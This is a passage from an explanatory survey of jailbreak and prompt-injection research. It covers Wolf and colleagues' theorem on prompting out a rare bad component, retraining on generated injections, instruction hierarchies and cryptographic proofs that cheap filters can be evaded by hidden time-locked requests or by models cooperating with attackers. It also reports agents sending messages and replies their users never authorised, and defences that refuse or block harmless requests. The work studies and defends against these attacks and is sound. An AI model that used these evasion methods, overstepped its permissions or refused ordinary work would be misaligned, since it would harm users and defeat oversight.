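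These measurements come from small models that are now old. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues for this, so it is weak evidence about today's leading models. Its method trains a model to write an assessment of the request, then a decision, before it replies. The effect of training then spreads across the whole assessment, peaks around the decision, and fades afterwards, when the safety-trained and untrained models converge. The model has more opportunity to recognise a harmful request, but if it makes the wrong decision, little in the later tokens is likely to stop it.

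### A theorem about rare behaviour

Deeper training can make harmful replies rarer still. But *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, making a behaviour rare is not enough to block every jailbreak.

They give every sentence a score B between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. For a model P and a prompt s, B_P(s) is the average score of the next sentence the model writes. They then describe the model as a mixture of two distributions over text:

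P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is the badly behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Sampling from the model is like choosing one component at random at the start and generating all the text from it. If α is one in a billion, P₋ is almost never chosen.

The theorem needs α to be greater than zero, and it needs two further conditions. After every possible prompt, the average score of P₋ must be no higher than some negative number γ. The two components must also remain distinguishable, however long the text becomes. Formally, in text drawn from P₋, the logarithm of the ratio between each new sentence's probability under P₋ and its probability under P₊ must average more than some β > 0. Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt s for which

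B_P(s) < γ + ε

and a length of (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β sentences is enough. In words, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad component.

The proof rests on Bayes' rule. A reader who sees a page of insults will conclude that the rude author probably wrote it, even if that author was very unlikely to be chosen. A prompt changes the balance between the components in the same way:

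(weight of P₋ after s) / (weight of P₊ after s) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies this ratio by about e^β on average, so the ratio grows exponentially and eventually overcomes any fixed α, however small.

A short prompt can be enough. With α at one in a billion, ε at 0.1 and β at 5, the formula gives a length of about five sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half. Wolf and colleagues also considered generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one. This safeguard adds only log(n)/β to the required length, which is less than one sentence for a hundred replies. Under some further assumptions, a system prompt that encourages good behaviour increases the required length in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals also count as evidence for P₊, so the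 attacker needs more text than in a single prompt.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B Chat, mainly using disagreeable behaviour. They could not extract the model's real components, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used it in place of P₋. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences of the copy's text, close to what their fitted values predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the pretrained one. They suggest, as an open conjecture, that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to bring out with a prompt.

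The abstract describes the theorem as applying to any behaviour that has a finite probability, which is too broad. The theorem applies only to behaviour that comes from a *persistent* bad component. Suppose a program ignores its prompt and makes each sentence an insult with a probability of one in a million, so no prompt can make insults likely. The theorem does not cover this program because P₋ would have to keep producing insults while retaining a fixed weight α, and the probability that the program produces such a run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. An ordinary language model gives every token some non-zero probability, so the abstract's wording would cover every possible output.

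Real models readily take on a tone or character that a prompt suggests, so they plausibly contain something like the bad component. But nobody has shown that a current model satisfies the theorem's conditions exactly, and Wolf and colleagues leave that question to future work. The theorem does not rule out that developers could remove the bad component by training a model to keep refusing however long a hostile prompt becomes.

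The theorem also concerns only how bad the next sentence is, and one rude sentence is much less serious than a working set of dangerous instructions. It covers only the model, so a separate classifier might still block the prompt or the reply. The theorem is therefore a poor basis for claiming that every jailbreak is unavoidable. It does show why a very low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use should not reassure testers much. If a coherent bad mode remains, making it extremely rare adds only a few sentences to the prompt an attacker needs.

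*Mission Impossible* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption. It assumes that an attacker can shift the probabilities of a model's replies a limited distance towards harm, and proves that the attack will probably succeed unless those probabilities start in an extremely safe region. Much of the conclusion depends on this assumption about how far a prompt can push a well-trained model, which is what developers most need to find out.

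### Retraining on known attacks

Wolf and colleagues assume that the model's weights stay fixed, but developers who discover an attack can retrain the model to resist it. Retraining takes many examples, so they often train a second model to generate attacks, then add the ones that work to the training set.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether a more successful attack generator also produces better training data. The study concerns prompt injections against agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or banking software. Two existing generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked a small open model called Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer hijacked the model on 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith hijacked it on 69% and produced 7,132.

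The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each set. They then tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods absent from both training sets, and recorded the result of the most successful method. Attackers hijacked the model on 11 of the 40 tasks when it had been trained on 4,282 attacks, and on 19 when it had been trained on 7,132.

The researchers had trained these copies by rewarding them for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection. They also tried training by imitation, in which the model copies recorded good behaviour, and repeated both versions with Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks were hijacked. Its last column is for a third generator, which He and colleagues built themselves.

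| Model and retraining method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith produced more attacks than RL-Hammer for both models, but its set gave the better defence in only one of the four setups. This is weak evidence that extra attacks harm the defence. Three of the four gaps are only one or two tasks. The fourth is between 11 and 19, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if the two results were independent samples. For the Llama model, the sets contained 1,671 and 1,783 attacks, so those results barely test the effect of size. The results still cast doubt on the assumption that a generator with a higher success rate reliably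 gives the defender better training data.

He and colleagues think the generators were producing many rewordings of a few techniques. A generator earns a reward for each success, so it can keep earning rewards by reusing a technique that works. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had already reported that it could satisfy their variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) suggests that a vendor testing an agent against thousands of successful attacks may be counting the same attack many times.

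To check this explanation, the researchers catalogued the techniques in each generator's attacks at regular intervals during training. A language model then graded how well each catalogue explained a separate set of attacks, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving after the first two intervals. PIPETTE's generator, which earns an extra reward for a successful attack that its existing catalogue cannot explain, reached about 0.60. These results support the explanation but don't settle it, because nobody has checked the grader against human judgements and the researchers say they have not shown that low variety was the only cause.

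*AutoPI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers added generated attacks clustered around two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites evidence that training on more jailbreak techniques improves resistance to new jailbreaks, even with the same number of training examples. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tries to reproduce an earlier finding that attacks become less varied when the attacking and defending models train together.

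PIPETTE also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the latest data contains instructions and whether the action serves the user's request. Ordinary retraining had made agents worse at tasks without attacks, cutting the Llama model's completion rate from 40% to between 15% and 30%. With the full PIPETTE method, that model completed 41% of these tasks, and Qwen3-4B improved from 62% to 65%. On average, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against either model in AgentDojo, the collection of simulated tasks that the 40 test cases came from.

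Attackers did better when they could keep revising their attempts. The researchers allowed them up to about 250 tries per task and tested three models trained with the full method. The best attack hijacked Llama-3.1-8B on one of the 40 tasks, Qwen3.6-27B on two and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on four (10%). Before this training, the same attack had hijacked GPT-OSS-20B on 37. The 10% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which simpler attacks had already hijacked an undefended Qwen3-4B. But a small model wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues accept that an attacker with a larger budget might succeed more often.

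Larger developers may be able to generate more varied attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker at OpenAI whose attempts appeared highly varied on inspection, even within a single training environment. Its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This is consistent with retraining helping, although other changes between models could also have contributed.

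He and colleagues generated all their training attacks against the original model and then retrained it once. They acknowledge that a single round cannot reveal weaknesses that appear only in the retrained model. *AutoPI* mentions a case in which training introduced a new weakness. Developers had trained a model to recognise injections in tool results, and early versions became more likely to follow instructions planted in text that a user pasted in.

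## Why prompt injection cannot be recognised from the text alone

Whether an instruction is an injection depends on who gave it and what the user wanted, and its wording often reveals neither. Training that makes a model wary of instructions in tool results but more obedient to instructions in pasted text has only taught it where injections usually appear.

### The same sentence from three senders

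Suppose an office worker's AI agent, which can read and send email, comes across the sentence "Send the report to Anna". The worker may have typed it. It may be a step in a checklist that the worker wrote last month and has just asked the agent to carry out. Or it may be in a stranger's email that the agent opened because the worker wanted a summary of the morning's messages. In the first two cases the agent should send the report. In the third it should mention the request in its summary and send nothing.

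A jailbreak that asks for dangerous instructions gives a classifier some objectionable content to detect, but a prompt injection may contain none. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent read a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. People send such letters legitimately, so a rule about content would not have flagged this one.

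A classifier that sees only the sentence "Send the report to Anna" has to treat every sender alike, just as it would a parent and a poisoner who ask the same question about household products. If it blocks the sentence with probability b, it catches a share b of the injections and wrongly blocks the same share of the legitimate requests. Its miss rate, 1 − b, and its false positive rate, b, always add up to 1, as they would if it ignored the text and blocked at random.

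A classifier cannot always recognise an injection even when it sees the whole document. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains an instruction to send the completed report to an address below. The instruction is part of the content to summarise if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to do what the document says. Knowing the sender is not enough either, because a trusted colleague can also ask for something the user never authorised. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injection together with the user's task and the system's policies, so the same words can receive different labels in different settings.

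Some existing detectors respond mainly to harmful content. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three of them on a harmlessly worded instruction planted in an ordinary document. Their average attack scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were 0.070, 0.005 and 0.003. The first detector had given the instruction 0.523 when it stood alone, so the surrounding text helped to hide it. The other two, both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, responded to how harmful an instruction sounded and hardly at all to where it appeared.

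### Claims that only the outside world can settle

An email can also claim that the recipient's assistant already has authority to act. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which made either this claim or an ordinary request. They measured how often a detector scored a random email with the claim above a random email without it. Meta's Prompt Guard did so 43% of the time and Prompt Guard 2 did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

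This is a narrow test, and somebody could probably train a detector to notice the extra clause. But a detector that blocked every email containing such a claim would also block the emails in which the claim is true.

The researchers also gave the emails to models that could see the user's request. When the user had authorised replies, Llama-3.3-70B correctly sent one more than 97% of the time. When the user had asked only for a summary, it still replied to about half the emails. SecAlign-70B, a version of the same model trained to resist injections, replied to 85–88% of them without permission. The models had the information they needed but failed to use it, and training against familiar attacks seems to have made this worse.

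Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and under what conditions it may pass. An attacker can lie about any of these. The agent then faces two possibilities, that the claim is true or that an attacker made it up.

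If nothing the agent can check distinguishes the two worlds, it must act with the same probability q in both, so it carries out the attack with probability q and blocks the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. The arithmetic is the same as for the single sentence, but it now covers an agent that sees the whole conversation, its own memory and the result of every check it can run. The proof does not show that such a pair of worlds always exists, so the "may" in the paper's title is important. Whether one exists depends on which checks are available, and the agent can often tell the two worlds apart by verifying a signature or asking the user.

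### What a database can separate and a language model cannot

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart. The programmer supplies a template such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and if a visitor types a command into the blank, the database searches for it as a name instead of running it.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) trace the same kind of flaw back to early payphones. The telephone network signalled the end of a call with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone, and people used it to make free calls. Telephone companies eventually moved the signals to a separate channel that callers' sounds could not reach.

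David C argues that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that language models can be fixed in a similar way. Databases process instructions and data differently, so engineers had a real difference to enforce. A language model only predicts the next token, so detecting injections, marking data and training models to prioritise instructions are all attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that has none. In June 2026 the security researcher Ariel Fogel made a similar point at a London conference, saying there was still no reliable way to enforce different levels of privilege within one sequence of tokens (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

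A second difference would remain even if engineers removed the first. People often want an agent to act on what it reads, whereas nobody wants a customer's name to change what a database does. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe an email that requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay if the approval is genuine. If its designers prevent the email's contents from affecting its decisions, it will ignore genuine approvals as well as false ones.

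David C prefers to think of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C recommends that they assume a language model will sometimes be fooled and design the system around it accordingly.

### Separations that the model has to learn

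Developers have nevertheless tried to build something like a parameterised query for language models. In StruQ ("structured queries"), an application supplies its instructions and its data separately. Ordinary software joins them with reserved separator tokens and removes any copies of those tokens from the data, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The researchers then train the model on examples with extra instructions in the data section, teaching it to ignore them.

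The software enforces the first half of this arrangement, but only training supports the second half, in which the model treats text after the separator as data. Chen and colleagues brought the success rate below 2% for every type of hand-written attack they tried. On a Llama model, the rate fell from 97% to 9% for an attack in which another language model wrote the injections, but only from 97% to 58% for one that used the target model's weights to optimise its text. They describe the system as not yet fully secure, whereas a true parameterised query would have blocked all of these attacks.

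An instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several levels of authority. OpenAI's version, which Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) set out in *IH-Challenge*, ranks messages from the system first, then those from the application's developer, the user and finally the tools, which include web pages and search results. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the top. The set of acceptable replies then shrinks level by level:

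Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

In the bookshop example, the developer forbids spoilers, so only replies without them are acceptable. The user asks for an answer in French, which narrows them to those in French. If the chatbot then reads a web page with an instruction to reveal a book's ending, none of the remaining replies would comply, so the chatbot ignores the instruction.

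Taken literally, this rule applies only when instructions conflict. "Send the report to Anna" does not conflict with a request to summarise the morning's email, because the agent can do both. To reject the instruction, the model has to judge that the worker wanted only a summary. Attackers already benefit from this gap. *SecPO* (2026) trained agents on injections and then examined 140 attacks that still worked. In 75 of them, the agent also completed the user's task. The injections often presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in that task.

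Models also have to learn to follow the ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions from the system and the user. Some models gave an instruction more weight when it came from the system, some gave it less, and others gave it the same weight. The conflicts concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, so the models might behave differently when more is at stake. Telling a model about the ranking does not seem to be enough. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark in which models performed much worse when instructions conflicted, and explaining the ranking in the prompt barely helped.

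Further training helps. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, against an automated attacker that kept revising its messages. Across 16 tests, the average share of replies that respected the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. The participants succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the retrained one, although they made more attempts per task against the latter. Adding a second model to check the replies lowered the figure to 7.1%.

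Other researchers have changed the model's internal design. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so the same word has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. An attacker cannot write text that undoes the rotation. But the model still has to learn how the rotation should affect its behaviour, and someone still has to decide which tokens count as data. For the worker's checklist, that decision depends on what the worker has just asked for.

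### Blocking the user's own task

A detector that discarded every document containing anything like an instruction would avoid these judgements, but it would also discard the checklist and many other harmless documents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched web data for phrases typical of injections and found 31,206 matches, of which it confirmed 15,387 as injections after checking the context. Harmless matches included tutorials, software documentation and news articles about prompt injection. A filter that blocked every match would have been wrong about half the time.

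Trained detectors make similar mistakes. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on safe prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override", and on the same prompts with those words removed. The table shows the percentage of safe prompts that each detector blocked.

| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts | Safe prompts with trigger words | The same prompts with those words removed |
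|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8 | 53.9 | 23.8 |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1 | 58.5 | 47.7 |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 1.7 |
| FMOPS | 65.3 | 86.7 | 78.7 |
| Deepset | 65.9 | 87.6 | 86.7 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points from trigger words, compares the first two columns, whose prompts come from different collections. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because only the trigger words differ between them. There, the words account for 30 points of ProtectAIv2's errors and less than one point of Deepset's, so Deepset blocked most of these safe prompts for some other reason. The set contains only 113 prompts, so small differences mean little.

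Li and colleagues found a related pattern in models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. When given two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Without StruQ training, the model refused the second only 4% of the time. Attacks tended to come late in the training prompts, so the model could easily learn to treat a late position as a sign of an attack.

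Adjusting a detector's threshold does not necessarily stop it from blocking harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and scored them with F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of blocked texts that were attacks. A perfect detector scores 1. One detector scored above 0.98 on a standard test but blocked about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics that the researchers took from public sources. They tried every threshold, and none gave an F1 of at least 0.95 while blocking no more than 10% of those prompts. Even at the best settings, the detectors blocked between 23% and 28% of them.

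Adding harmless prompts that looked like attacks to the training data almost eliminated errors on test prompts written in the same style, but most of the errors on the public test prompts remained. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult test prompts, so the figures can't be used to predict how often a detector would block ordinary users. In a less extreme test, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a combined defence flagged 5.7% of legitimate retrieved texts. Most of the flagged texts contained instruction-like language, as documentation for system commands does.

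A defence can also look good because its test never requires the agent to act on what it reads. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 defences and concluded that 34 could not support tasks that require this, such as following the setup instructions in a software project. Five common benchmarks put the whole task in the user's prompt, so a defence can ignore everything else without lowering its score. When Wang and colleagues tested defences on tasks that depended on outside text, Progent stopped almost all attacks that tried to make the agent use the wrong tool, but it also cut the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack to below 30%.

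Stronger defences do not always reduce performance this much. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) tested a defence for models that detect phishing websites and found that it did not materially harm sufficiently capable models' judgements of legitimate sites. This is an easier case, though, because a phishing detector never has to obey the page it examines and can treat every instruction there as evidence.

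Training can also directly discourage a model from refusing harmless requests. A model told to protect a password can learn to refuse any request that mentions one, which satisfies the instruction without learning which instructions take priority. Guo and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that looked forbidden in the training data and counted refusals as failures. When they left these examples out, the model became slightly more robust, but its average helpfulness score fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

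### Whether the problem can be solved

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully ...". It said the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees difficult, but it was optimistic that finding attacks internally and retraining its agents on them would keep reducing the risk in practice. OpenAI sells these agents, so it has a reason to present the remaining risk as manageable, though it had little to gain from admitting that the risk would remain.

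David C advises developers to make attacks harder, to monitor for them, and above all to restrict what the system can do once one succeeds. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. David C also warns against products that promise to stop prompt injection and against lists of banned phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

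By March 2026 OpenAI had moved closer to this position. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes screening inputs for developed attacks as the same problem as detecting a lie, "often without necessary context", and recommends limiting the damage a deceived agent can do. The company still expects a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person in the same job.

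Some evidence supports that expectation, at least where the context reveals what the user wants. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited responsibility and then a request that fell outside it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these requests with no prior history, and 7.0% after one to ten legitimate requests. The rate fell less for Gemini 3 Pro, from 32.2% to 24.2%, and for GPT-5.4, from 36.2% to 24.5%. All three still carried out more than 90% of the requests they were supposed to. But an attacker who can influence the early exchanges could use that history to make a later request look normal.

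A clear instruction from the user helped even more. In another test, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with one that required writing to somebody outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user said in advance that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero. The test involved no attacker, so it measures how well the agents understood their permission and gives little evidence of how they would handle deliberate deception.

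Training can also make the remaining attacks more expensive. In *SecPO*, the average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The higher cost might deter someone who sends injections to thousands of strangers, but it would hardly deter an attacker who wants one company's accounts.

How far better models can reduce the rate depends on whether the agent has the information it needs to judge an instruction. If the worker asked for a summary, the agent can tell from that request that it should not send the report, and such failures should become rarer as models improve. But if an email states that the head of department has approved a refund, even a very capable agent cannot tell from the email whether that is true. It can recognise that it does not know and ask, but every question returns some of the work to the user. Wang and colleagues found that 10 of the 41 defences already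 rely on people in this way, and they list how much of this users will tolerate as an open problem.

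## Limits on filters that compute less than the model they guard

A filter can miss a harmful request, even when the prompt contains all the information needed to detect it, if detection takes more computation than the filter can perform. If the model behind the filter can perform that computation, it can interpret the request that the filter let through. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that a filter much faster than the model it guards cannot prevent this in every case, although their proof relies on specially constructed models.

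### Why filters are cheap

A guard classifier has to examine every message, though most are harmless, and a large classifier adds to the cost of each one and keeps the user waiting. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the same work, gives Meta's Llama Guard 4 as an example of a small filter. It has about 12 billion weights and is much smaller than models such as GPT-5. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out that when a developer learns of a new jailbreak, adding a filter is far cheaper than retraining the model.

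Ball and colleagues argue that a filter as capable as the model would make little sense. If people trusted the filter, they could use it in place of the untrusted model. If not, they would first have to make it safe, which is the original problem. But a company might still pay for a second large model to check the first, so the argument is a reason to expect filters to use less compute than the models they guard, not proof that they all must.

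### Texts that a fast program cannot tell apart

Suppose a filter receives prompts from two sources, one innocent and one hostile, and blocks some of them. Cryptographers measure how well it separates the two by its advantage:

advantage = | (share of hostile prompts it blocks) − (share of innocent prompts it blocks) |

A filter's advantage is 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it blocks at random. Two sources of prompts are *computationally indistinguishable* for a class of programs if no program in that class has more than a negligible advantage. The prompts may still differ, and a slower program might separate them perfectly, but a filter in the class that blocks 1% of innocent prompts catches only about 1% of hostile ones. The classifier that had to judge "Send the report to Anna" without knowing the sender had much the same problem.

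Time-lock puzzles can create this situation. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed them in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future. The sender can lock the message quickly, and anyone can open it, but only after a set amount of computing. In their version, the solver receives a starting number r and a number n, which is the product of two secret primes. The solver squares r, keeps the remainder after dividing by n, squares that remainder, and so on, t times in all. The result is the key to the message:

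key = r^(2^t) mod n

If the primes are 7 and 11, n is 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The sender, who knows the primes, can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and use the remainder, 4, as the new exponent, so the key is 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows how to take this shortcut without first finding them. Extra processors hardly help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Nobody has proved that no faster method exists, so any theorem that uses these puzzles has to assume that none does.

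### The theorem on input filters

Let M be any language model that takes about t steps to produce a token, and let G be any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, such as a program that imitates ordinary users. Ball and colleagues prove that there exist an altered model M′ and a source of hostile prompts G′ with these properties:

- On almost every prompt from G, M′ behaves exactly as M does.
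- For each harmful request in a chosen set, G′ can produce a prompt to which M′ responds almost exactly as M would respond to the request itself.
- No filter that runs in far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1, can distinguish the hostile prompts from the innocent ones with more than a small advantage.

The theorem assumes that the squaring puzzle is secure, and the 2025 paper leaves open whether any other time-lock puzzle would work. The innocent prompts must vary enough to leave room for a hidden message. Harmful requests must be rare among all possible hidden messages, so that an ordinary prompt almost never triggers one by accident. The filter's developer may test the model on prompts while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights or internal states.

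The proof relies on the random numbers that software uses to draw each token. G turns a string of random bits into the words of an innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues replace those bits with a harmful request locked in a puzzle, disguised so that no fast program can tell it from random bits. The resulting prompt might be an ordinary question about gardening, so a filter that looks for strange or scrambled text finds nothing. M′ recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and answers the request. If a fast filter could recognise these prompts, anyone could use it to distinguish a locked puzzle from random bits, which contradicts the assumption that no fast program can do so.

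The researchers also prove versions that cover much slower filters, including filters that compute more than the model. In these versions, M′ cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker uses. No filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any practical amount of time) can then recognise the hostile prompts. These versions need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they apply only if somebody has sabotaged the model or the model has come to work against its developer.

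### The theorem on output filters

An output filter sees both the prompt and the reply, so it has more information than a filter that sees only the prompt. The second main theorem states that for any model M whose replies are varied enough, there exist an altered model M′ and a measure of harm H′ such that the replies of M′ are harmful according to H′, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the replies of M. M′ takes about as long to run as M, and the result holds even for filters that use more computing than the model.

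The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles are secure. It also assumes that neither the model nor the filter can consult the measure of harm, though both may have learned from examples of harmful and harmless replies. The measure represents what happens after somebody uses a reply, which can involve far more computation than the filter performs. The proof reuses the earlier idea by having M′ hide locked content in its choice of words and having H′ count a reply as harmful if unlocking that content reveals something harmful.

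Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of clients. A filter might not flag the plan, and the harm would appear only when the company followed it.

The researchers choose the measure of harm as well as the model, which limits what the theorem shows about any particular definition of harm. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. If the bookshop's chatbot gives away a novel's ending in plain English, the filter can find the spoiler in the output. The theorem therefore matters less for jailbreaks that aim to produce directly usable text than for those that aim to produce plans and designs whose effects are hard to foresee.

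The theorem on input filters also does not prove that an attacker can get past an input filter and an output filter used together. M′ answers a hidden request almost exactly as M would answer the same request made openly. An output classifier that reads only the reply would therefore catch harmful answers from M′ at nearly the same rate as harmful answers from M. An attacker can get past both filters only if the harm is also hard to detect in the reply.

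### From constructed models to real ones

The 2025 paper concedes that its models "may exhibit contrived behavior". No ordinary developer would train a model to search for puzzles in the random bits behind a prompt. According to *Lecture 18*, Marinov and Fitzgerald's (2026) notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of the theorem's authors, the theorem shows that for every model, there exists *another* model that a filter with less compute cannot protect. It does not show that an attacker can jailbreak any particular model already in use.

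The theorem supports the claim that no filter using less computation than the model it guards works for every model. This is narrower than Quanta Magazine's conclusion that the results should hold for any filter-based system and any future technology. The theorem also applies when the filter is the only protection. If safety training makes M refuse a harmful request, M′ will also refuse the hidden version of that request.

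Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter must work for any model, because its supplier cannot inspect the model it guards. A single model that defeats every filter that computes less than it does is then enough to refute a general promise of safety. This argument is good for a regulator, or for a company that sells filters for other companies' models, but weaker for a developer who knows how its own model was trained and wants to know whether one filter protects that model.

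They also appeal to the history of cryptography, in which weaknesses that first looked artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. People had regarded one flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain as a theoretical curiosity until an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. This history is a reason to take contrived weaknesses seriously, but we can't tell from it how often they become practical, and people tend to remember the ones that did. In October 2025, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues reported a practical counterpart that got past the input filters of several deployed models that no one had altered for the purpose. Their result is stronger evidence than the Ethereum theft that a gap in computing power matters for language models.

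The theorem is also limited to filters that compute far less than the model. If ε were one half and a model took a trillion steps to produce a token, the theorem would rule out filters limited to far fewer than a million steps. It would not cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power, and many real filters may be closer to a tenth than to a millionth. The 2026 version nevertheless concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's and access to its internals. The proof shows that a filter with far less computing power cannot protect every model, but it does not establish how much would be enough.

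Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, consider an attacker with quadratically more computing power than the defender, such as a trillion steps against a million. They show that every classification task a program can learn then has either an attack that fools all defenders of a given class or a defence that works. So even a very large computing advantage does not guarantee that the attacker wins. For tasks where a model generates content, this either-or result fails when the advantage is less than quadratic.

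### What the theorems leave out, and at what price

The theorems do not cover a classifier that reads the model's internal activations. When M′ unlocks a hidden request, the request has to appear somewhere in its computation, and a small classifier might find it there without repeating the work of unlocking it. But such a classifier needs access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack, and its developer has to adapt it to each model. Falling outside the theorems also does not guarantee that it will work. Ball and colleagues advise governments that auditors should have access to a model's internals, including its weights.

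The main theorem on input filters does not apply to a filter with as much computing power as the model, but such a filter loses the savings in cost and time that made filters attractive. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that an attacker might still fool it with inputs designed for that purpose. If the model cooperates with the attacker, the versions of the theorem that use keys still apply, however large the filter is.

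Safety training avoids the gap in a different way, because the model that understands the request also decides whether to refuse it. The 2025 paper's title refers to this as not separating intelligence from judgment. Combining them does not make the model's judgment reliable, though, and the theorem of Wolf and colleagues describes a separate way a prompt can overcome safety training.

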